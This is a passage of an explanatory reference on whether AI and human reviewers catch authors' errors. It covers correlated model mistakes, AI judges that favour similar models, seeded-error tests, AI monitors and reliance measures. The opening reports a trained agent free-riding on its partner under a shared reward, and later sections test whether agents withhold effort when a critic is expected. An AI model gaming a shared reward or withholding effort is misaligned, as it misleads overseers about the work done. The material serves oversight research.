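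Training had slightly lowered the pair's score on a mathematics test, from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction not to send trivial replies raised it to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still contributed less than it had before training. Both agents ran on the same weights with different instructions, so the model seems to have learned to do less in one role rather than lost the ability to reason.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divided each turn's credit by the number of turns. When a short exchange and a long one earned the same reward, the formula tended to favour the short one, and exchanges are shorter when an agent contributes nothing. Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The score reached 78.4% once the researchers also gave each step credit for its influence on the next and rewarded the reasoning agent for starting again when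 it had gone wrong.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure. It happens because an agent that gets full credit for its partner's work has little reason to do its own, the same cause Holmstrom described in human teams.

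## Can a reviewer catch the errors its author cannot see?

A reviewer can catch some of the errors an author cannot see, but often a smaller share than it would catch in work the author had not checked, because people and AI models tend to find the same things hard. Using an AI reviewer made by a different company helps less than one might expect. A reviewer can help a lot if it has information the author lacked.

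Suppose a billing program contains 100 errors. Sixty are slips, such as a wrong variable name, and 40 come from misunderstanding the tax rules. In a self-check, the author finds 50 of the slips and none of the misunderstandings. The table compares two reviewers that would each find 60 of the 100 errors if the author had not checked the program first. It assumes that the slips the author missed are no harder for the reviewers to find than the other slips.

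| | Slips | Misunderstandings | Total | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the unchecked program | 60 | 40 | 100 | – |
| Reviewer A finds | 54 | 6 | 60 | 60% |
| Reviewer B finds | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60% |
| Errors left after the self-check | 10 | 40 | 50 | – |
| Reviewer A finds | 9 | 6 | 15 | 30% |
| Reviewer B finds | 5 | 30 | 35 | 70% |

Reviewer A misses 35 errors and reviewer B misses 15, because the self-check had already removed most of the errors that reviewer A is good at finding.

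### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to get around individual blind spots with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so a mistake does no harm unless most of the versions make it on the same input. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student worked from the same specification to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more.

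The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two occasions, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at the precision the programs used.

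About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may remove most of the individual slips, leaving mainly the shared faults. If a self-check does the same, the errors it leaves will be the ones a similar reviewer is most likely to miss.

The experiment covered one short program, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original paper concluded that the method may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, not that it is useless.

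Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by agents from different companies.

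Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. Voting couldn't get below 419 failures in groups where at least two programs had made the circle mistake, because the wrong answer won the vote.

### Language models share mistakes

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

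A reviewer that would have made the same mistake is likely to accept it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading overrated those less accurate than the model that supplied the answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

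The models in both studies are now well out of date, but newer research has similar findings. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

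Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much such a correlation matters. Let p₁ be the share of errors that one checker misses, p₂ the share that the other misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If ρ is zero, only the first term remains, which is the escape formula for independent checks. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss 30% of errors and ρ is 0.36. Then 16.6% of errors get past both of them. The reviewer catches 70% of all errors but only 45% of those the author missed. Reducing ρ to 0.26 raises the 45% to 52%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but choosing a reviewer that misses only 20% of errors raises the 45% to 58%.

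The two values of ρ come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true. The researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their written answers. In one set of internal readings, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. A second method of reading the activity gave 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a reviewer's family is a poor guide to what it will miss. The models judged fixed claims, and their errors might be more closely correlated if one judged the other's work.

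*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by a Claude model and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Claude's three rounds of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result also depends on which reviews are paired.

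### Finding more errors but fixing fewer

A reviewer can also find most of the errors and still do little to improve the work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a small Gemini model attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted each answer or rejected it with a written criticism, and the Gemini model revised each rejected answer once. Tanveer compared three reviewers on the same answers: the Gemini model itself, a mid-sized model from another family, and a Llama model too weak to solve the problems.

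| | Self-review | Other family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Correct answers rejected, of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejections per repair | 6.6 | 2.3 | – |
| Correct answers at the end | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Without review, 52 answers were correct, compared with 58 with self-review and 64 with the reviewer from another family. The gain of 12 was statistically significant, but the gain of six wasn't. The difference between the two kinds of review could also be chance.

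Self-review failed even though the model had some ability to tell its wrong answers from its correct ones. It rejected a much larger share of the wrong answers, but often couldn't produce the right answer afterwards. Of the 41 wrong answers it rejected, 23 became different wrong answers and nine stayed the same.

Self-review looked safer than it was because the author usually kept its correct answers when the reviewer rejected them. It kept 15 of 18, and the three it changed all became wrong. In one case, it changed a correct 17 to 7 after the reviewer wrongly said it had overcounted circles. If it had abandoned all 18, only 43 answers would have been correct at the end, fewer than with no review. A team that looks only at final results could therefore think its reviewer is harmless, then see quality fall when it switches to an author that follows criticism more readily.

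This was a small experiment with one author model and only numerical answers. A usage limit cut off 16% of the reviews by the model from another family. Tanveer counted those as acceptances, which may have lowered that model's catch rate. The reviewers differed in capability as well as family, so the results don't show which mattered more.

### Bugs that the code doesn't reveal

Some errors can't be detected from the finished work alone. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that without a specification, an AI reviewer checks code against itself rather than against what it was meant to do. He tested this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Each AI reviewer examined each function five times.

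In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, and Claude found all of them in every review. In the second, each function broke a convention of some profession, and Claude's detection rate was 100% for three bugs, 80% for one and 0% for the last. The code contained clues to the three bugs it always found. An insurance calculation, for example, divided by a fixed 365 days. The bug it never found was in a function that estimated interest rates between known points. The function used a straight line where the bond market's convention uses logarithms, but nothing in the code looked odd. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the function correct.

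The third experiment used four AI tools. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| Function with the planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

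The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini always detected the swap, but Claude's output gave the swapped times as the official rule. A reviewer with different training can therefore help if it has learned a rule that the author hasn't. None of the tools had learned the rule about diagnosis codes, so adding more of them wouldn't have helped.

Small clues in the code greatly affected whether the reviewer found the bug. In the gas function, Amazon Q at first found the bug in all five reviews. After Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at the problem, Amazon Q found the bug in only two.

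Tests written from the specification caught all 15 bugs, but whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test his argument, so the detection rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so the panel is less varied than it looks. Newer models may know more of these conventions, but no model can have learned a company's unpublished billing policy in training.

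### When the same model can review its own work

A model can still review its own work usefully if it looks at something new. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the same model wrote and reviewed reports, spreadsheets and code. It attempted each task ten times, then reviewed the attempts in fresh contexts, with access to the source files but not to the correct answers. In one context it investigated points where the attempts disagreed, and in another it looked for mistakes that all the attempts shared. In a third, it weighed the findings, chose an attempt and corrected it.

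Suppose two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives it as 120 million dollars. The first context finds that the 100 million came from a draft report and that the final report has 120 million. The second checks the currency in the source and finds that all three figures should be in euros.

On average across five benchmarks, this process scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points higher with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing among the same ten attempts by majority vote gained less than one point with either model. Zhang and colleagues think the reviewer does better than the author because it can concentrate on particular claims and look up evidence about them. It can also use the ten attempts to decide where to look. Removing the written guidance on common mistakes lowered the average scores by about two points.

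Besides evidence, a narrower task seems to help the reviewer. When the model had the same files and tools but only one instruction, to score the attempts, its choices gave about half the gain over a single attempt.

The reviewer was still weakest on errors that the attempts shared. On one benchmark, 34% of the values that all ten Opus attempts agreed on were wrong. When the attempts agreed on the whole answer, choosing among them gained only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 when they disagreed. In about 70% of the shared errors that the reviewer did not correct, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step.

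### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can be independent of an author by having different information, different training or a different task, or by not having seen the author's reasoning. Choosing a model from another company changes only the training, and possibly not by much. The specification experiments and *VeriHarness* suggest that different information and a different task can matter more, though neither compared all four kinds of independence.

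Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewer plausibly helps, but this is less certain. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it is presented as someone else's. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that reviewing in a new session helps because the model then treats its work as external. But in his later data, a new session scored only slightly better than one review in the original session, and the difference could be chance. In the harness study, critics that saw the full record of the agent's work did no worse overall than critics that didn't.

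A reviewer that can't see the author's conversation may also not know what the author was supposed to do. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted defects in 47 software designs, each with a scripted conversation between the developer and the AI that drafted it. In one, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes. New AI reviewers that could read the conversation found 98.3% of such conflicts between conversation and design, while those that saw only the design had almost no way to know about them. Reviewers with the conversation also found 94.8% of the agreed decisions that the design left out, compared with 62.4% for those without it.

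The two groups did about equally well on defects visible in the design itself (87.5% with the conversation, 88.4% without), so reading the conversation didn't noticeably bias the reviewers. But the scripts stated each decision clearly, whereas a real conversation may also contain the author's mistaken assumptions. Farrag suggests giving reviewers a short record of the decisions instead, which nobody seems to have tested. For the billing program, the reviewer would get the client's request, the agreed decisions and the tax tables, but not the agent's explanation of why its code is correct.

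## How can a team tell that it has stopped checking its own work?

A team can tell by measuring how many errors its authors catch before the reviewer sees the work. Few teams have that figure. They have counts of review comments and bug fixes, and changes in these can suggest that self-checking has declined but can't confirm it, because harder work or a better reviewer could have the same effect. The most direct test is to plant known errors in a draft before the self-check and count how many the author finds. Repeating the test without the reviewer can then help show whether authors are making less effort because they expect a reviewer to catch errors, or have lost the skill to find them.

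### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to look further |
|---|---|---|
| More errors per piece reach the reviewer | The work got harder or the pieces got larger | Compare pieces of similar size and difficulty |
| Authors are first to find a smaller share of the errors | The reviewer improved and now finds errors that used to escape | Run the new reviewer on old submissions |
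| Submissions contain obvious mistakes | Authors sensibly leave those mistakes to the reviewer | See whether subtler mistakes have increased too |
| Authors accept corrections without discussion | The corrections are right | Check a sample of the accepted corrections |
| Work stalls when the reviewer is down | Company rules forbid release without a review | See whether authors test their work while they wait |

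The share of errors that authors find first is especially easy to misread because it can fall when the reviewer improves. Suppose a draft starts with ten errors, the author finds six, and the reviewer finds two of the other four. The author has found 75% of the known errors. If a new version of the reviewer finds all four, the reviewer's count doubles and the author's share falls to 60%, although the author's checking hasn't changed. To see whether a new version of the reviewer finds more errors, a team can keep a set of old submissions and run each version on them.

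Obvious mistakes are better evidence that a team has stopped checking its own work than a rising number of mistakes, which could also come from more difficult work. If a billing program crashes as soon as it starts, the author probably never ran it. Typing errors are weaker evidence, since an author may reasonably leave them to a reviewer that reliably catches them.

Asking people how carefully they check their own work isn't enough to show whether they still do it. The students who overlooked more defects on circuit boards reported as much effort as the rest. Confidence is no more reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in a computer-use agent's work faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised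 a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to expose particular faults.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that AI companies look for signs of inattention in transcripts of people's work with agents. Companies could use the transcripts to measure how precisely people specify a task, how often they question the agent, and how long they inspect its output. Neither steady nor falling figures would prove whether people understand the work, and Bodkin and colleagues would use them only to decide where to look more closely.

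### Planting errors before the self-check

Seeded errors let a team measure the author's catch rate directly, because the tester knows how many errors there were to find. A test could go like this:

1. The team agrees that tests will take place, but authors don't know when. The tester picks kinds of error that have caused trouble before, including missing steps as well as wrong ones.
2. When a draft is complete but the author hasn't yet checked it, the tester plants the errors and keeps a list.
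3. The author checks the draft as usual, expecting the usual review.
4. The tester compares the submission with the list before the reviewer sees it.
5. The tester removes any planted errors that remain, and the normal review goes ahead.

Planting errors to test whether people check their work is easiest when an AI agent writes the draft, because the tester can alter the agent's code before the programmer reads it. Authors who wrote every line themselves may recognise a line that isn't theirs, which would inflate their scores. They could check a colleague's draft instead, but they might check it differently from their own.

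The tester has to score the work before the review as well as after it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. That figure is useful for judging the whole system, but excellent monitors could keep it low even if the human reviewers had stopped checking.

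A team can learn little from a test with few planted errors. Suppose an author catches 28 of 40 planted errors in January and 12 of 40 in June. If the author's checking had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. The true fall in the catch rate is probably between 20 and 60 percentage points. A fall from 7 of 10 to 5 of 10 is almost no evidence of a decline, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time.

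The tester should also count false alarms, since an author who marks every line as faulty will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure of sensitivity that accounts for both:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the author flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). If an author's hit rate on planted errors stays at 70% while their false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 30%, their d′ falls from 2.17 to 1.05, which means they have become much worse at telling errors from sound work.

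Measuring false alarms requires items that someone has verified as sound. In Gan and Gan's example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 faulty and 100 sound items. That is precise enough to detect a fall like the one above but not a small decline.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports already use seeded errors on a large scale, through a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Security officers press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, they inspect the bag again with the fake removed. Under European Union rules, officers who catch too few of the fake threats must take extra training.

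Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who caught more of the fake threats tended to catch more of the real items, but on average they caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. Similarly, a programmer who catches 90% of planted bugs may catch a smaller share of real ones.

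A score consistent enough for comparing groups required about 100 fake threats per officer. Decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining, require a more reliable score, which took an average of 214 fake threats per officer. Few software teams could plant that many bugs for each programmer, so they should use seeded errors to judge the team rather than to rank its members.

The officers' scores rose over the four years and ended so close together that even a group comparison required 189 fake threats per officer. The officers may have become better at their jobs or learned to recognise the stored pictures. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 officers rated a sample of 600 such images and considered about 34% unrealistic in some way. For example, a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe, or lay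 on top of a purse where no attacker would put it.

Officers who notice such flaws may start looking for them instead of threats. A team can reduce this risk by planting copies of its own past bugs and using each one only once.

Authors also shouldn't learn the result of a test until they have submitted the work. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who only encounter fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake one. A programmer who hears that a draft contains no planted errors may likewise assume it has no real ones.

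The tests can also make people more careful than usual. Airports welcome this, since fake threats are partly meant to keep officers alert, but the scores then overstate how well people do when nobody is testing them. Pistillo and colleagues expect the same problem with tests of AI companies' reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test two companies' AI monitors, but they know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

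### Removing the reviewer, with and without warning

A team can't detect lost skill if it measures only how well people do with the reviewer's help. In Gan and Gan's model, organisations cut back on training and practice as their automated checker improved. Simulated staff with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors while it worked, but 21.5% when it first failed. With the weakest checker, they caught 86.8% while it worked and 75.0% when it first failed.

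To find out why an author misses planted errors, a team can run the test in two ways. In the silent version, the team removes the reviewer without telling the author. In the announced version, the team tells the author beforehand that nobody will review the work. The table shows two possible sets of results for an author whose catch rate was 70% before the team adopted the reviewer.

| Author's catch rate | Effort withheld | Skill lost |
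|---|---|---|
| Before the team had a reviewer | 70% | 70% |
| Reviewer silently absent | 40% | 40% |
| Reviewer announced absent | 65% | 42% |

An author who recovers to 65% after learning that they are working alone still had most of the skill and wasn't using it, while one who stays near 42% has probably lost skill. This interpretation is this reference's own, and no study seems to have tested it.

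Both versions put the work at risk. The silent one is riskier because the author believes a reviewer will catch whatever they miss. The team must therefore remove the planted errors and fully review the work before anyone uses it.

The silent version is most useful when the reviewer comments while the author is still working. An author who sees no comments may assume the draft is sound. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes an AI code-review system that logs a run as unreviewed when every reviewer fails, so that nobody mistakes an empty list for a clean result. If the comments arrive only after submission, the tester can get the same figure by scoring the submission before the review starts, without removing the reviewer.

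An author who sensibly leaves some errors to the reviewer can find as many in total as one who is making less effort, but the kinds of error each misses can help to tell them apart. Suppose the reviewer nearly always catches half of the 40 planted errors and usually misses the other half, and two authors each find 16 of the 40 in the silent version. An author who finds 2 of the errors that the reviewer catches and 14 of those it misses has divided the work well, while one who finds 8 of each has just looked less hard.

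The announced version also has weaknesses. Authors who suspect a test may try harder than they did before the team used the reviewer. Others may skim so habitually that they keep skimming despite a day's notice, which would look like lost skill. Repeating the announced version over several weeks would help distinguish the habit from lost skill.

Many teams already use a reviewer and have no earlier baseline, but they can still compare the two versions. A large gap between the scores would show that authors are not checking as well as they can. Two similar low scores could mean either that the authors lost the skill or that they never had it. With 40 planted errors in each version, a gap between scores of 40% and 65% is only slightly larger than chance would plausibly produce.

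Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the checker alone on the same items. In their model, people who catch 50% of errors alone and a checker that catches 80% alone should catch about 91% together, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If they catch only 82% together, the people are adding very little. They may be deferring to the checker or noticing the same things it does. The prediction assumes the checker reports how suspicious each item is and doesn't just pass or fail it.

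### Comparing two separate lists

A team can estimate the author's catch rate without planting errors by having the author and the reviewer check the same draft separately. Suppose the author finds 20 errors and the reviewer finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The author found 10 of the reviewer's 15, which suggests a catch rate of about 67%. At that rate, the draft contains about 30 errors. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so about five remain unfound.

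This is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ errors, with m on both, the simple estimate of the total is n₁n₂/m. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses an adjusted version, the Chapman estimate:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

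In the example, this gives 29.5 errors instead of 30. Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection and tried it on 13 reviews. They couldn't check their estimates because nobody knew the true number of errors.

In ordinary work, the author corrects errors before the reviewer sees the draft, so the team can't compare what each of them found. To make that comparison, the team would need to save a copy of the draft before the self-check, have the reviewer check that copy, and hide the findings until the author has finished. This takes little extra effort with an AI reviewer. The team can then track the share of the reviewer's findings that the author also found. If that share falls from 67% to 30% over several months, and the reviewer and the type of work haven't changed, the author's self-check has probably weakened.

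The estimate is too low when the two checks share blind spots, because the formula treats the checks as independent. If the draft also contains ten errors that neither check could catch, both lists stay the same and the estimate is still about 30, but 15 errors remain instead of five.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed those seven errors.

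A good division of labour causes the opposite problem, an estimate that is too high. If the author and reviewer look for different things and share only three findings, the simple formula estimates 100 errors in total, and the team will think that 68 are still hidden.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the team decides that two comments describe the same error. With 12 matches in the example instead of 10, the estimated number of unfound errors drops from five to two, and with eight matches it rises to more than ten. Even if the matching is perfect, chance has a large effect on an estimate from two short lists. In the example, anywhere from zero to about eleven unfound errors is plausible.

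*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors. A team with only an author and a reviewer can instead add up its counts over many drafts. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs only the total errors found by the first checker alone, by the second alone, and by both.

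### Can authors explain the work and reject bad corrections?

People who can't explain how their own change works probably haven't checked it well. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a formal test of this, called a comprehension audit, for companies that develop advanced AI. An independent auditor chooses a recent piece of work, studies it, and then calls in the people responsible with too little notice to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain the design, how the code behaves, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer the questions.

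For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must give an adequate answer. The auditor grades the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, based on what people understood when they approved it, not on what they have learned since. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. The audit isn't meant to punish individuals, and auditors should allow for anxiety and for people not speaking their first language.

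If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, nine randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure, and 17 have a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, reaching those chances takes 45 and 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues haven't yet tried the audits in practice. Passing one wouldn't prove that anyone had looked for errors, since an author can fully understand a program without testing it. A smaller team could try a simpler version by asking an author to explain one randomly chosen change before the review comments arrive.

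To tell whether authors accept corrections too readily, a team needs to know which corrections were wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure this. A person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. There are two rates to calculate:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
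- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

For example, an author judges 60 passages as sound or faulty and then sees the AI's verdicts. In 20 cases the author was wrong and the AI was right, and the author switches in 18 of them (90%). In 10 cases the author was right and the AI was wrong, and the author keeps the original judgment in only 3 (30%). When they disagree, this author usually adopts the AI's verdict, whether or not it is right. The two agreed from the start in the other 30 cases, which, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, can't show whether someone is relying on the AI.

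*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which counts how often people change their answer to match the AI's. In the example it is 25 out of 30, which combines 18 good changes with 7 bad ones. Separate rates for good and bad changes are more informative, though *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds limited research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

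Asking for a first answer also makes authors do a self-check they might otherwise have skipped, so these rates measure how authors treat the reviewer's findings, not whether they would have looked for errors unprompted. To test authors during normal work, a team could add a few wrong corrections to the reviewer's comments, count how many the authors accept, and then undo the accepted ones.

### Running the same tests on AI agents

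These tests are easier to run on AI agents, because a team can start an agent from the same point many times with no memory of earlier tests. To see whether an agent relies on its critic, the team can give it the same drafts with planted errors, telling it in some runs that a critic will check the work and in others that nobody will. The team then scores what the agent submits before any critic sees it. If the agent finds fewer errors when it expects a critic, it is withholding effort.

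An agent can't lose skill unless its weights change, so if it does worse under both sets of instructions than it did a month ago, the likely causes are a new model version, a change to the agent harness, or harder tasks. The instructions shouldn't mention how many drafts contain planted errors, because the agent might adjust its checking to that figure, as Lijo's AI reviewer did.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a similar procedure for testing an AI's scientific judgment. The tester works out the correct answer independently, saves a verified copy, and introduces one known error into another copy. The tester then compares how the AI responds to a neutral request and to an explicit request to audit the work. An AI that finds the error only when asked to audit can check the work but doesn't do so by default.

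A team can find out how much the final result depends on the AI reviewer by removing it. The team can also log which check found each error first, how long the error had gone unnoticed, and whether the agent fixed it.

Kwon's records show why a log is useful. Kwon tested several versions of an AI review system on code with planted defects. In one version, the first pass found the defect in 15 of 24 runs, and a second pass raised that to 18. Another version used identical first-pass prompts but found the defect in 20 runs on the first pass and 22 after the second. Someone comparing only the final scores might conclude that the version that reached 22 had a better second pass, but its whole advantage came from the first pass.

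### How many tests are enough?

Repeating a test on the same material adds less evidence than it seems to. Kwon planted defects in eight files and had each version of the system review every file three times. A one-pass version found the defect in 14 of 24 runs, and a two-pass version found it in 22. Treating the runs as 24 independent tests gives a p-value of 0.017, which researchers would normally call significant, but those runs covered only eight files.

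But the three runs on a file usually succeeded or failed together, so Kwon compared the two versions file by file. The two-pass version did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If neither version were better, all five differences would favour the same version about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵ = 0.0625), so the result was no longer significant at the 5% level. Kwon estimated that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't help.

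The same problem affects tests on people. The calculation for 28 and 12 out of 40 treated each planted error as a separate test. If all 40 were in one program that its author checked on a bad day, they would be closer to a single test. Spreading the errors over many authors and drafts gives a more trustworthy result.

Testing many people can also mislead a team. If a team tests 12 authors whose checking hasn't changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance that at least one author will appear to have changed. Testing only the people who had a bad month is misleading too, since most of them would have done better the next month anyway.

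Showing that errors are rare takes the most evidence. If a share q of finished drafts contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen drafts are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true share is below q, this chance must be under 5%. Lijo gives a rule of thumb of about 3/q clean audits, or about 60 for a 5% limit and 300 for a 1% limit. If one audit finds an error, the 1% limit takes about 470 audits.

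The rule assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they find only 80% of errors, the team needs a quarter more audits. Lijo recommends that auditors examine the finished work without knowing whether the author had AI help. Even a long run of clean audits can't show that the author is still checking, because the AI reviewer may be catching every error. To find out, the team has to measure what share of errors the author catches before the review.

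## Which arrangements keep authors checking their own work?

The arrangements with the best evidence are asking people for their own judgment before they see the reviewer's, and running checks automatically so that nobody has to remember them. Judging first makes people accept fewer of an AI's mistakes, but it takes time, and in the main experiment it didn't raise their overall accuracy. Automatic checks removed every planted error in a recent experiment on AI agents, but they caught only errors that a program could find by recalculating a number. Explanations, warnings and short training help less than one might hope. No study seems to have followed authors for months to see whether any arrangement keeps them checking.

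### Judging before seeing

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

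Sometimes the workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. At other times, they had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
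| Right choice, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

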